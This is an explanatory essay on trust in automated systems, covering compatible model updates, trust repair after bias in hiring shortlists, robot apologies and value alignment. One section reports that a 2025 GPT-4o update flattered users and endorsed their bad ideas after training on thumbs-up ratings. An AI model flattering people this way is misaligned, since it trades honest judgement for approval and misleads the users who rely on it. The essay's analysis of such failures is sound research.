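Suppose the manager's program rates each application as suitable or unsuitable, and she has 100 applications, 60 from engineers and 40 from shop staff. She knows from experience that the program is rarely wrong about engineers but often wrong about shop staff. She accepts its ratings of the engineers and reads the 40 shop applications herself, judging 38 correctly. The supplier then releases an update. The table shows two possible updates, with invented figures, assuming she keeps dividing the work this way.

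| Correct judgements | Old version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program on 60 engineers | 59 | 51 | 59 |
| Program on 40 shop staff | 21 | 37 | 29 |
| Program on all 100 | 80 | 88 | 88 |
| Old correct answers kept | – | 72 of 80 (90%) | 80 of 80 (100%) |
| Manager and program together | 97 | 89 | 97 |

Both updates raise the program's accuracy from 80 to 88 per cent. With update A, though, the manager makes eight fewer correct decisions, because the program's new errors all concern engineers, whose applications she no longer reads. Its large improvement on shop staff doesn't help her, since she still reads those applications herself. Update B doesn't change how many correct decisions she makes until she finds out that the program has become better at judging shop staff.

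She could adapt to update A by reading the engineers' applications and leaving shop staff to the program. If she judged engineers as accurately as she judges shop staff, she would get 57 right, which makes 94 with the program's 37. This is still fewer than before, and she would be reading 60 applications instead of 40. She would also have to notice the change first, which will take longer if she believes that machines stay the same.

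In tests on three kinds of high-stakes decision, Bansal and colleagues found that standard machine learning methods did not produce compatible updates. This is unsurprising, because ordinary training minimises a total penalty for errors, L, and penalises new errors no more than old ones. They propose minimising L + λD instead, where D is the penalty for errors only on cases the old version got right. If the developer sets λ to zero, training proceeds as usual. A larger λ makes the new version keep more of the old version's correct answers, but may reduce overall accuracy.

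The measure counts every old correct answer equally, whether or not anyone relied on it. If an update misjudged a shop applicant whom the old version had judged correctly, its compatibility would fall, but the manager would lose nothing because she reads that application herself. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore extends the method to account for each user. Certain versions of the extended method gave some users a considerably better balance between accuracy and compatibility, but gave others a worse one.

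### Two changes to GPT-4o

Users of ChatGPT experienced two abrupt changes of this kind in 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind the service. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company explained in May that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Small trials with users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release.

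In this case the machine had changed partly in response to its users, which is what participants in the experiments on learning seemed to want. But a thumbs-up shows that an answer pleased someone, and people are often pleased to hear that they are right. If the manager gave a thumbs-up whenever a chatbot agreed with her first impression of an applicant, training on her ratings would favour agreement over good judgement, and her trust might rise as the advice got worse.

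In August OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Many users protested. Some had built working routines around the old model, while others missed its warmth. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on for their work.

The protests show that some users cared more about the model staying the same than about any improvements in the new one. They do not show how many users felt this way, because people who complain in public are not a random sample. Someone can also miss a chatbot's manner without having trusted its answers. Bansal's measure would not have predicted the reaction, because it requires a correct answer for each case and there is no correct answer to how warm a reply should be.

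## What happens when a machine breaks a moral rule?

Most experiments on trust in machines use failures that cast doubt on ability, such as a missed soldier, a misread X-ray or a poor forecast. But a shortlisting program can also leave out qualified women week after week. If a colleague did this, the manager would probably question his integrity as well as his ability to read CVs. It is less clear what she would conclude about a program, which may have no principles.

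### Incompetence and dishonesty in people

People tend to infer more about someone from a dishonest act than from a poor piece of work. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, attribute this to different assumptions about ability and honesty. People assume that an able person can do badly when tired or careless, but that an incompetent person cannot do very well. They therefore treat one excellent shortlist as strong evidence of ability, and one poor shortlist as only weak evidence against it. They also assume that a dishonest person often behaves honestly, for instance when someone is watching, but that an honest person never cheats. A single dishonest act can therefore convince them that someone is dishonest, while a single honest act is only weak evidence of honesty.

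Kim and colleagues used this asymmetry to predict how an accused person should respond. An apology admits guilt but signals that the person intends to do better, while a denial rejects guilt but doesn't signal any change. They expected an apology to work better after a failure of competence, because the admission would do little damage and the prospect of improvement would matter a lot. After a failure of integrity, they expected the admission to be so damaging that a denial would work better.

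In one experiment, 200 students acted as a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a filmed job interview. The recruiter in the film mentions a rumour that the applicant once filed a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. In one version the applicant had not known the tax rules, and in another she had done it on purpose. She then either apologises and says it will not happen again, or denies it and blames office politics.

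When the rumour concerned a deliberate act, students who saw the denial rated her integrity higher and were more willing to hire her and give her responsibility. When it concerned ignorance, the apology generally worked better. The predicted pattern did not appear in ratings of her competence, or in the students' general willingness to put themselves at risk.

In a second experiment, 444 students also learned whether the state accounting board had found the applicant guilty or innocent. The pattern held for four of the five measures, this time including willingness to take a risk. Students trusted her less if the ruling contradicted what she had said. However, when she was guilty of deliberate misfiling, a false denial left her hardly worse off on most measures than an honest confession. Neither response seemed to restore trust completely, since it generally stayed below the level that a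 separate group had reported before hearing the rumour.

The effect of taking blame also depends on the type of failure. Kim, Dirks and colleagues (2006), in *When More Blame is Better than Less*, showed 189 students versions of the same story in which the applicant always apologised, but either took the blame herself or attributed the error partly to outside causes. Taking the blame repaired trust better after a failure of competence, while pointing to outside causes worked better after a failure of integrity.

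The advice to deny dishonesty may not fully apply to organisations. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* (Brühl, Basel and Kury, 2018) reports an experiment with 368 people on how organisations respond to an ethical failure. Participants found an apology more credible than an excuse or a refusal to accept fault, which helped to restore trust, but in another respect the apology repaired trust less well than either.

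Kim's accountant filed the same wrong return in every version, so the students were reacting to the stated reason for the error. The same mostly male shortlist could likewise come from a colleague who prefers men, a colleague who unintentionally misjudges women's qualifications, or a program trained on the records of a firm that used to hire men.

### Four rounds of mostly male shortlists

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Langer, König and colleagues, 2022) compared reactions to shortlists of job applicants from a human and from an automated system. The 121 participants imagined hiring trainees for an insurance company. In each of twelve rounds, they received a new shortlist from the same source. At first, they trusted a colleague more than an automated system.

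Each list gave the photograph, age, experience, school grade and strengths of six to eight applicants. Participants had read that the company valued customer satisfaction, innovation and diversity. The first two goals were included partly to make diversity less conspicuous. In each round, participants judged the list's fairness, rated their trust in the source, and accepted or rejected the list. They could also look at statistics on all the applicants, including the proportion of women. In six rounds, they also rated the source's ability, integrity and benevolence.

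In rounds five to eight, most of the applicants on the lists were men. Before round nine, participants received a message that acknowledged this, noted that about half of all applicants had been women, said the problem had been solved, and apologised. Langer and colleagues call the message an excuse, but it resembles an apology in Kim's sense because it admits the fault and blames nobody else. From round nine, the lists were no longer mostly male.

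The colleague lost more trust than the system, although Langer and colleagues had predicted the reverse from research on alarms and similar aids. The last two columns of the table show how strongly the size of each change depended on whether the source was human or automated. The measure is partial eta squared, the share of variation that this difference accounts for once the other factors in the analysis are set aside. By a common rule of thumb, .01 is small, .06 medium and .14 large.

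| Rating | System compared with colleague in round one | Difference in the fall after biased lists | Difference in the recovery after the excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Lower | .14 | .09 |
| Integrity | Higher | .07 | .12 |
| Benevolence | No difference | .02 (not significant) | .02 (not significant) |
| All three combined | No difference | .10 | .09 |
| Trust | Lower | .11 | .13 |

Wherever the difference was significant, the colleague's rating fell further and recovered more than the system's. But participants accepted lists from the two at almost the same rates. They accepted 73 per cent of the colleague's lists in the first four rounds, 27 per cent of the biased ones and 73 per cent after the excuse. For the system, the figures were 69, 28 and 69 per cent.

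It is hard to tell whether the excuse restored trust, because balanced lists returned at the same time as the message and no group saw them return without it. In the X-ray experiments, trust recovered without any apology once the errors stopped. Participants may also have understood "solved" differently for the colleague and the system, since a colleague might have had training, while somebody else would have had to repair the system.

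The colleague's recovery does not fit easily with Kim's results, in which admitting an integrity violation was the worse choice. But the message did not say that anyone had favoured men on purpose, so participants could have thought the lists were a careless mistake. They also saw four new lists before the experiment ended, whereas Kim's students had only the accountant's statement and, in the second experiment, a ruling on her past.

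The effect of warning participants about errors is less certain. Langer and colleagues expected ratings of the system to fall less after the biased lists if participants had been warned that it could make mistakes. Instead, participants who had read the warning lowered their ratings more after the biased lists and raised them more after the excuse. They also accepted 74 per cent of the system's later lists, compared with 62 per cent among those who had not read it. Langer and colleagues suggest that the warning weakened the belief that a system always behaves the same way, so participants took both the biased lists and the excuse more seriously. This explanation is plausible, but the groups that worked with the system had only 25 and 35 members.

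The researchers also excluded 90 of the 211 participants. They dropped 13 for technical problems or for not following instructions, and 77 for misremembering the mostly male rounds, whether the source was human, or whether they had read the warning. When they put those 77 back, most of the results held, but most of the effects of the warning were no longer significant. The evidence for a weaker reaction to the system is therefore stronger than the evidence for the warning's effects.

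The evidence comes from a narrow sample. Of the final participants, 93 per cent studied psychology and 79 per cent were women. Their average age was 23 or 24, and none had to work with the people they hired. Professional recruiters might react more strongly because they know a biased list can lead to a lawsuit. The two integrity items, on bias and objectivity, were also almost identical, and neither measured whether participants accepted the source's principles.

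### One list instead of four

Kares and colleagues ran two similar experiments, one about hiring and the other about choosing employees for a bonus. Each participant saw a single list of twelve people, which was either half women or mostly men and came from a human, an automated system, or the two working together. The averages below are calculated from the published regression results. The last column shows the fall in trust as a share of the largest fall possible, given that the lowest rating is 1.

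| Task and source | Trust after a balanced list (1 to 5) | Trust after a mostly male list | Share of trust lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, human | 2.92 | 2.46 | 24% |
| Hiring, system | 2.20 | 1.94 | 22% |
| Hiring, both together | 2.93 | 2.52 | 21% |
| Bonuses, human | 3.35 | 2.80 | 23% |
| Bonuses, system | 2.80 | 2.38 | 23% |
| Bonuses, both together | 3.45 | 3.06 | 16% |

Kares and colleagues found no significant difference in how much trust the three sources lost, which seems to contradict Langer's result. But the system lost slightly less trust than the human in both experiments, and the estimates are very imprecise. For hiring, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from the system losing 0.44 points more than the human to losing 0.85 points less. The researchers wanted 191 participants in each experiment but got 170 and 154.

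A single mostly male list is also much weaker evidence of bias than four in a row. Suppose half of all suitable applicants are women and sex plays no part in the selection. A list of eight would then include at least seven men about once in 28 times, and four such lists in a row would occur about once in 650,000 times. Someone who sees only one such list can reasonably attribute it to luck, whether a person or a machine compiled it.

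Participants trusted the joint source about as much as the human alone, although they knew nothing about how the person and the system divided the work. This could help a firm persuade its staff to accept automated selection, but it could also falsely reassure them. A colleague who approves every list without reading it adds no protection against bias. Kares and colleagues point out that a person can even make a system's decisions worse.

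### Less trust to lose, or no standard to break

One explanation for the weaker reaction to the system in Langer's experiment is that it had less trust to lose. This fits the system's lower starting ratings for trust and ability, and the experiments of Kares and colleagues, in which the human and the system lost almost the same share of the trust people had in them. It would also explain why trust in the system recovered less, since there was less to regain.

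A lower starting point cannot be the whole explanation for the system's smaller loss of trust. On integrity, the system started with a higher score than the colleague, yet it lost less. On the three factors combined, the two started level, and the colleague ended up below the system after the biased lists. The conclusion holds even though these starting points come from the first round only, and the two integrity scores had already begun to move differently by the third.

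Perhaps people do not hold machines to moral standards. The acceptance figures show that participants applied a standard to the system's lists, because they rejected biased lists from both sources equally often. But people can reject a list without morally criticizing its source. The manager would also send back a list with half the names missing, without accusing the printer of wrongdoing. Participants may have judged the lists by the same rule but drawn different conclusions about who or what produced them.

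Bigman and Gray (2018) argue in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* that people see morality as requiring a full human mind, one that can both think and feel. People may therefore consider a machine unfit to make moral decisions if it seems to lack such a mind. Someone who believes this has reason to keep a program out of hiring. But if the program is used and produces a biased list of candidates, the same belief makes it harder to see the bias as a sign of bad character.

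### Outrage and motive

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies of how people react to sex discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. Bigman and colleagues attribute the difference to people's belief that a machine lacks the motivation to be prejudiced. On this view, much of an observer's anger at a colleague who leaves out women comes from suspecting that he wanted to.

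In a study of more than 150 technology workers in Norway, those who said they knew more about artificial intelligence were still less outraged by algorithmic discrimination, according to the news release *People less outraged by gender discrimination caused by algorithms* (2022). In another study, participants were more outraged when they learned that the algorithm's programmers were men at a company known for sexist practices. People may therefore blame an algorithm's makers if they have a reason to suspect them. This resembles Lee and See's view that automation carries its designers' intentions, but here the intentions reduce trust.

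The effect also applied to good conduct. Bigman and colleagues found that a company's reputation gained less when an algorithm reduced inequality than when its employees did. People seem to see less of a moral choice in an algorithm's actions, whether good or bad. Leniency towards machines would not explain why they also give less credit. People were also less likely to find a company legally liable for discrimination by its algorithm. This matters to rejected applicants, who are harmed even if nobody intended to reject them for their sex.

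Evidence from one of the same researchers casts doubt on the explanation by motive. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster, reported four studies with 1,252 people, in which participants saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who committed the same discriminatory act. The reversal could be due to the scenarios, the wording of the questions or news coverage of biased algorithms, but it is difficult to tell from a poster, which gives less detail than a full article. If people can readily attribute sexism to a program, the weaker reaction in Langer's experiment may not hold where people have come to expect biased machines.

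People can lose trust in a machine without feeling outrage. A manager might feel no anger at a program that leaves out women and still refuse to use it again because she expects it to repeat the error. With a colleague, anger and distrust usually come together, since both depend on what she infers about him from the omission. For decisions about a program, the expected repetition is a more useful guide than outrage, because a biased program used by hundreds of firms can exclude far more women than one prejudiced colleague, even if people resent it less.

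### When a robot apologises

If people see a machine's moral failure as a defect, fixing the machine should reassure them more than an expression of remorse. Many designers have nevertheless given machines the verbal responses that people use. *From 'Automation' to 'Autonomy'* (de Visser, Pak and Shaw, 2018) sets out a framework for this, arguing that machines that act more independently should actively manage people's trust in them, much as people do in their relationships. After a damaging error, the machine tries to repair trust, for example by apologising or explaining. When people trust it too much, it should lower their trust, for example by showing how uncertain it is. Kim's experiments include nothing like this second task, because the accountant only ever wanted to be trusted more.

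Robots' apologies and promises can restore trust, but their timing matters. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) had 319 people leave a virtual office building in an emergency with a robot that had already guided them badly. An apology, a promise to do better or an extra reason to trust the robot each helped when it came as the robot next asked them to follow, but not immediately after the mistake. A promise may be easier to act on just before a decision that depends on it.

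*"I Don't Believe You"* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) applied Kim's design to a robot. In a competitive game with 82 participants, the robot broke a promise, presented this as a failure of either competence or integrity, and then apologised or denied it. Participants were most likely to retaliate when the robot had shown a lack of integrity and denied it, although this combination had worked best for Kim's accountant. The results may differ more because of the evidence than because a robot was involved. Kim's students had heard a rumour, while the players had experienced the broken promise themselves, and Kim's second experiment showed that people punish a denial that the facts contradict. The retaliation also suggests that people can react to a robot's conduct as a wrong, at least when it makes them a promise in person.

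Apologies and other verbal attempts to repair trust seem to become less effective as failures continue. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that failed repeatedly and followed each failure with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of the four fully restored people's perceptions of the robot's ability or integrity, and denials did worst. It is reasonable to lose trust in any coworker this way, human or robot, since each new failure is evidence that the last promise was empty.

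A robot's apology may restore some of the trust lost when it fails. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people do simple construction tasks with a four-legged robot. It fetched foam bricks for a small wall, or went to a storage area and reported how many bricks were left. After a failure, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants then regained 44 per cent of the trust they had lost in the delivery task and 38 per cent in the counting task. Some of that trust might have returned even if the robot had stayed silent, so these figures don't show how much the apology itself restored.

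The recovery came mostly from questions about interaction and communication. Ratings of competence recovered only in part, and ratings of the robot's autonomy changed least. Participants seem to have given the robot credit for how it handled the failure without concluding that it had become much better at the job. That is sensible, because showing a sad face does not make a robot better at counting bricks.

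Fetching the wrong brick is not a moral failure, so this experiment is weak evidence of how people would respond to an apology for discrimination. The manager can get better evidence than an apology by comparing each shortlist with the proportion of women among all the applicants, as participants in Langer's experiment could. If she does this for a few months after the supplier announces a fix, she can find out whether the bias has gone.

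## Is a machine trusted more when its values match the user's?

Participants in Langer's experiment had read that the company valued diversity, so the mostly male shortlists broke a standard they all knew. But many decisions have no agreed standard. If one manager wants applicants who can start immediately and another wants people she can train for years, a program that suits the first will irritate the second.

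Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist, who study how the public judges risks, treat a match in values as central to trust. In *Morality Information, Performance Information, and the Distinction Between Trust and Confidence* (2006), they distinguish trust from confidence. People trust someone whose values or intentions seem similar to their own. They have confidence when past performance leads them to expect that things will go as before. Luhmann uses "confidence" in a different sense. Sitkin and Roth drew a similar distinction between values and reliability, but Earle and Siegrist use the trustor's own values as the standard.

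The theory that shared values increase trust came from research on organisations that manage risks for the public. Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, cite a wildfire survey in which Colorado residents trusted the responsible agency more if they thought it shared their values. Researchers studying machines took up the idea late. Yokoi and Nakayachi (2018), in *The effects of shared policy of medical treatment on trust*, noted that engineers had linked trust in artificial intelligence to its perceived ability and integrity, but that few had examined the role of shared values.

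Having similar values is a stricter condition than integrity in the 1995 model, where the trustor only has to find the trustee's principles acceptable. For example, a patient may gladly accept a surgeon who is more cautious than she is.

### When different values look like errors

Trust and confidence are hard to separate in practice, because a person who sees only an agent's advice may mistake a difference in values for poor performance. The following example uses invented numbers.

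A physician and a decision aid both estimate the probability, p, that a patient has a disease that requires surgery. An operation is worthwhile if the expected harm of a missed case exceeds the expected harm of an unnecessary operation. If one missed case counts as much as k unnecessary operations, this means operating when

p × k > 1 − p, or p > 1 ÷ (1 + k)

The physician considers a missed case four times as bad as an unnecessary operation, so she operates when the probability of disease is above 20 per cent. The aid's developers considered it nine times as bad, so the aid advises surgery above 10 per cent. For a patient with a probability of 15 per cent, the aid advises surgery and the physician decides against it, although their diagnoses are the same.

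Suppose the aid's probabilities are accurate, so that 15 in every 100 patients it rates at 15 per cent have the disease. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, a tenth of patients fall in the disputed range. The physician will think the aid is wrong about these patients, although its diagnoses are as good as they could be.

Following up the patients won't settle the disagreement between the physician and the aid. About 15 of every 100 patients in the disputed range have the disease, so operating on all 100 means 85 unnecessary operations, while operating on none means 15 missed cases. Those missed cases are as bad as 60 unnecessary operations by the physician's weights, which favour operating on none, and as bad as 135 by the aid's, which favour operating on all. But the physician will see in the records that 85 per cent of the disputed operations were unnecessary,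 which looks like proof that the aid detects disease in healthy patients.

In Earle and Siegrist's terms, she will lose confidence in the aid even though the problem is a difference in values. More training data would not change the aid's advice about these patients, but moving its threshold to 20 per cent would end the disagreement. If the aid displays its probability as well as its advice, she can see whether it needs more data or a different threshold.

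### Shared goals and shared moral choices

Verberne, Ham and Midden (2012) ran an early test with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Their 57 participants read descriptions of systems that either shared their driving goals or did not. They rated the systems that shared their goals as more trustworthy and more acceptable. They also preferred systems that gave information while taking over part of the driving to those that took over without informing them. The participants did not drive in the experiment, so their ratings reflect what they expected from the descriptions. The experiment did not test whether the effect lasts with regular use.

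Ryosuke Yokoi and Kazuya Nakayachi studied moral choices instead of driving goals. They used versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can save several people by an action that kills someone else. Participants first said what they wanted a driver or doctor to do. Philosophers call saving the larger number the utilitarian choice, and refusing to deliberately sacrifice someone the deontological choice. Participants then read that a machine in the same situation had made either the same choice as theirs or the opposite one, and answered three questions that measured their trust.

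*Trust in Autonomous Cars* (Yokoi and Nakayachi, 2020) was the first paper in the series. *The Effect of Value Similarity on Trust in the Automation Systems* (Yokoi and Nakayachi, 2021) followed and added medical care. The sample sizes and preferences below come from Yokoi's doctoral thesis, *自動運転車に対する信頼の規定因の検討* ("an examination of what determines trust in self-driving cars").

| Machine and dilemma | Participants | What most participants preferred | Did a matching choice raise trust? |
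|---|---|---|---|
| Car: hit five people, or swerve and hit one | 128 | Utilitarian (about 80%) | Yes |
| Car: hit five people, or swerve and hit a woman and a baby | 71 | Deontological (about 80%) | No clear effect |
| The same dilemma | 196 | Deontological (about 60%) | No clear effect |
| The same dilemma, repeated later | 609 | Not stated | Yes |
| Car: hit two people, or swerve and hit one | 270 | Utilitarian (about 70%) | Yes |
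| Medical AI: treat one patient already in hospital, or two who arrive later | 605 | Deontological (about 80%) | Yes |

The first experiments suggested that sharing a deontological view made no difference to trust, but the larger repeat with 609 people found that it did. The first experiments probably missed the effect because their samples were small, although Yokoi warns that it may still vary with the dilemma. In those experiments, which also included a human driver, participants who preferred the deontological choice trusted the car less than the human even when both had made that choice. Shared values therefore do not necessarily lead people to trust a machine as much as a person.

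A matching choice may also affect trust by making the car seem more competent. Someone who thinks that hitting one person is obviously better than hitting five may see the opposite choice as a malfunction, as the physician does with the aid. The experiments cannot separate this effect from a reaction to the car's values.

Yokoi is also sceptical about applying the finding. Most people's preferences changed from one dilemma to the next, so a manufacturer that knew a buyer's answer to one could not infer the others. The experiments did not compare the effect of matching a user's moral values with that of driving safely and accurately. Safe, accurate driving matters on every journey, while a choice between killing one person and five may never come up.

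### General values and the situation at hand

Other researchers have tried matching people on much broader values. They mostly use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten kinds of human values, such as security, achievement, benevolence and tradition.

Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman used Schwartz's questionnaire to rank the ten values for each of 89 participants. Five chatbot agents then advised each participant on rescuing a hostage from a building. One agent promoted the participant's two most important values, the next promoted the third and fourth, and so on down to the last two. All five reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, which kept their apparent competence roughly equal. The rest of their advice differed. An agent that promoted security and self-direction, for example, let participants choose their equipment but told them to hand the kidnapper to the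 police.

The manipulation failed, as participants rated the second agent as more similar to themselves than the first, which was supposed to be the most similar. Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire was a poor fit for the task. Many people ranked self-direction and universalism high in their lives, but those values had little to do with saving a hostage, whereas security and stimulation were relevant. Participants may also have read different values into the advice than its writers intended, since the writers needed three rounds to agree on the wording.

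The researchers therefore dropped the five levels and compared how similar to themselves participants felt each agent was with how much they trusted it. The rank correlation was .46, and perceived similarity accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in trust. More than 72 per cent of participants chose to take in the agent they had rated highest on both. Fifty-five of them explained their choice; 42 per cent of the explanations mentioned common values and 23 per cent balanced advice.

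This supports Earle and Siegrist, whose theory is about perceived similarity. But because the manipulation failed, it is unclear whether perceived similarity caused the trust. Participants who liked an agent's plan may have both trusted the agent and felt that it thought as they did because they liked the plan.

Li and Xu (2025), in *Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction*, compared trust in AI with trust in people, which most of these experiments did not do. In their first experiment, 145 participants read opinions on social issues from two AI agents or from two people, one conservative and one open to change. They then imagined dilemmas in finance, health care and personnel work, and said whose advice they would seek and follow. Whether the agents were human or AI, participants preferred the one closer to their own views, by about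 0.8 standard deviations for seeking advice.

In the second experiment, 116 participants saw charts that compared their own Schwartz values with those of two agents. This time Li and Xu separated questions of fact from questions of value. Similarity mattered about equally for AI and human advisers on questions of fact, but less for AI on questions of value. Li and Xu suggest that questions about values remind people that an AI has none of its own, so they give less weight to an apparent match.

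If that is right, people pay the least attention to an AI's values when the answer depends on them most. But the evidence for the difference is mixed. The effect of question type on the gap between AI and human advisers was statistically clear for following advice (p = .006) but borderline for seeking it (p = .053). Li and Xu also used imagined scenarios and gave participants a chart showing which agent resembled them, which chatbot users don't get.

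### Why a simulation with chatbots cannot settle the question

Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025), in *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust*, ran an experiment of this kind without human participants. They instructed copies of a language model to hold one of Schwartz's values each, had them talk in pairs about hobbies or choosing housing, and then had each fill in a questionnaire on how much it trusted its partner.

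Average trust after the English conversations about housing was 4.5 for pairs with the same value, 2.9 for pairs with moderately similar values and 2.1 for pairs with opposed values. In Japanese the averages were 4.2, 3.6 and 3.4, so the pattern was the same but much weaker.

The result is not evidence about people, although Sakamoto and colleagues regard such simulations as a valid way to test theories in social science. Language models learn from human writing, which includes psychological research on similarity and many stories in which friends agree and enemies disagree. A model playing someone who values tradition may give a low score to someone who values pleasure because such stories usually go that way. The copies also had nothing to lose, so their scores do not measure willingness to be vulnerable. And each copy had only one value, while a real person who cares about tradition also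 cares about money and her children. The simulation can suggest hypotheses, which the researchers want to test on people.

### A robot that learns what its user cares about

All of the experiments described so far gave the machine fixed values. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), Bhat, Lyons and colleagues built a robot that estimates its user's values from her choices and adopts them. A companion chapter, *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), adds a simulation that helps explain the results.

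The user plays a soldier who searches a row of houses for gunmen. Before each house, a drone reports the probability of a threat, and the robot recommends going in either with or without an armoured vehicle. The vehicle prevents injury but takes time to arrive. The user makes the final decision.

**Values as weights.** The model represents values as the importance of health and time, with weights that add up to 1. If w is the weight on health, the reward for each house is

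reward = −w × (health lost) − (1 − w) × (time lost)

In the simulation, both an injury and a wait for the vehicle cost 10 points. With a threat probability of p, going in unprotected has an expected cost of 10wp, and waiting costs 10(1 − w). Waiting is therefore better when p exceeds (1 − w) ÷ w. For a user with w = 0.8, the threshold is 25 per cent. For a robot with w = 0.6, it is 67 per cent. They will disagree about every house in between, just as the physician and the aid disagree between 10 and 20 per cent. (The robot's planning also allows for the effect of its advice on later trust, which this calculation leaves out.)

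**Learning from choices.** In the model, a user with trust t, between 0 and 1, follows the recommendation outright with probability t. Otherwise she chooses for herself, and usually picks the option that is better by her weights, w. Each choice is therefore evidence about w, which can be estimated using Bayes' rule.

Suppose the robot considers w = 0.8 and w = 0.6 equally likely, the user's trust is 0.6, and the threat probability is 50 per cent. The robot recommends going in unprotected, but she waits for the vehicle. With the simulation's settings, a user with w = 0.8 would wait 35 per cent of the time and a user with w = 0.6 only 11 per cent. The probability of w = 0.8 therefore rises from 50 to 77 per cent. If she had followed the advice, it would have fallen only to 42 per cent, because she might have complied out of trust. This kind of robot therefore learns more when a user rejects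 its advice than when she follows it. The actual version considers a whole range of possible weights and uses their average as its estimate.

**Updating trust.** Trust follows a Beta distribution, like the manager's tally of the colleague's bad lists. Its average is

trust = α ÷ (α + β)

A successful recommendation adds a fixed amount to α and a failure adds a fixed amount to β, but these amounts differ between people. For example, someone with α = 6 and β = 4 has an average trust of 0.60. If a success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 2 to β, their trust rises to 0.64 after a success or falls to 0.50 after a failure.

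In this model, a recommendation succeeds if it turns out at least as well as the alternative would have, by the user's own weights. The same advice can therefore succeed for one user and fail for another. Because performance depends on values in this way, Earle and Siegrist's two attitudes merge.

The rule also scores each recommendation by what happened in that house, not by whether the risk was sensible. Consider a user with w = 0.8 and a robot that always advises going in unprotected. The robot fails whenever there is a gunman, so despite its different values it succeeds 70 per cent of the time if 30 per cent of houses hold one, but only 30 per cent of the time if 70 per cent do. In the simulation, different values greatly reduced trust only when threats were common. A very cautious user with an equally cautious robot will see it waste time in every house without a gunman, and simulated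 pairs of this kind had low trust although their values matched.

These results follow from the assumptions about trust, so they needed a test with people. Bhat and colleagues had 54 students search 40 houses with a robot's advice in each of three missions. In one mission, the robot assumed that the user shared its weights. In another, it learned the user's weights but still based its advice on its own. In the third, it learned the user's weights and based its advice on them. In the first experiment, with 30 students, the robot's starting estimate of the user's weights came from earlier participants. In the second, with 24 students, the robot started by treating all weights as equally likely.

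| Average per mission | Shared weights assumed | Learned but not adopted | Learned and adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good starting estimate (30 students)** | | | |
| Trust (0 to 1) | .73 | .71 | .72 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Team performance | 61 | 60 | 56 |
| **No starting information (24 students)** | | | |
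| Trust (0 to 1) | .42 | .45 | .65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Team performance | 46 | 49 | 52 |

Adapting helped a great deal when the robot started without information. It did not raise trust when the robot started with a good estimate, presumably because there was little left to learn. Most students cared more about health than time, so a robot with the typical student's weights already suited most of them. The robot would have had more to learn from a more varied group.

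The only significant difference in the first experiment was that students were less willing to rely on the adapting robot than on the one that assumed shared weights. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the adapting robot's small adjustments made it seem unpredictable. That would fit the protests over GPT-4o, but it is a guess made after the fact.

### Better matched, but better calibrated?

The students in the second experiment trusted the adapting robot more and felt that they performed better with it, but their measured performance did not differ significantly between the robots. The rise from 46 to 52 could be a real benefit that a sample of 24 was too small to confirm. But Bhat and colleagues suggest that the drone's report usually gave students enough information to decide for themselves. In their explanation, the adapting robot learned to recommend what students would have done anyway,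 and students trusted it more because its recommendations matched their own choices.

Agreement is a poor measure of how useful an adviser is, because an adviser that shares all of a user's judgements can only confirm them, as a flatterer would. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi set out the case for an algorithm that knows things its user does not. Neither the user nor the algorithm is always right, so one might expect them to do better together if their knowledge differs.

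The surgery example shows how similarity could mislead. The table compares two aids over 1,000 patients whose probabilities are again evenly spread. One is the accurate aid with a threshold of 10 per cent. The other shares the physician's threshold of 20 per cent but misses 20 patients who have the disease and should have had surgery. Harm is the number of unnecessary operations plus four for each missed case.

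| Whose rule | Disagreements with the physician | Missed cases | Unnecessary operations | Total harm by the physician's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The physician's, with accurate probabilities | – | 20 | 320 | 400 |
| Accurate aid with different values | 100 | 5 | 405 | 425 |
| Less accurate aid with her values | 20 | 40 | 320 | 480 |

The physician would agree with the second aid 98 per cent of the time and with the first only 90 per cent, yet the first would serve her better, even by her own standards. She cannot infer an aid's accuracy from shared values, but they still give her a reason for trust, because an aid as accurate as the first that used her threshold would cause less harm than either.

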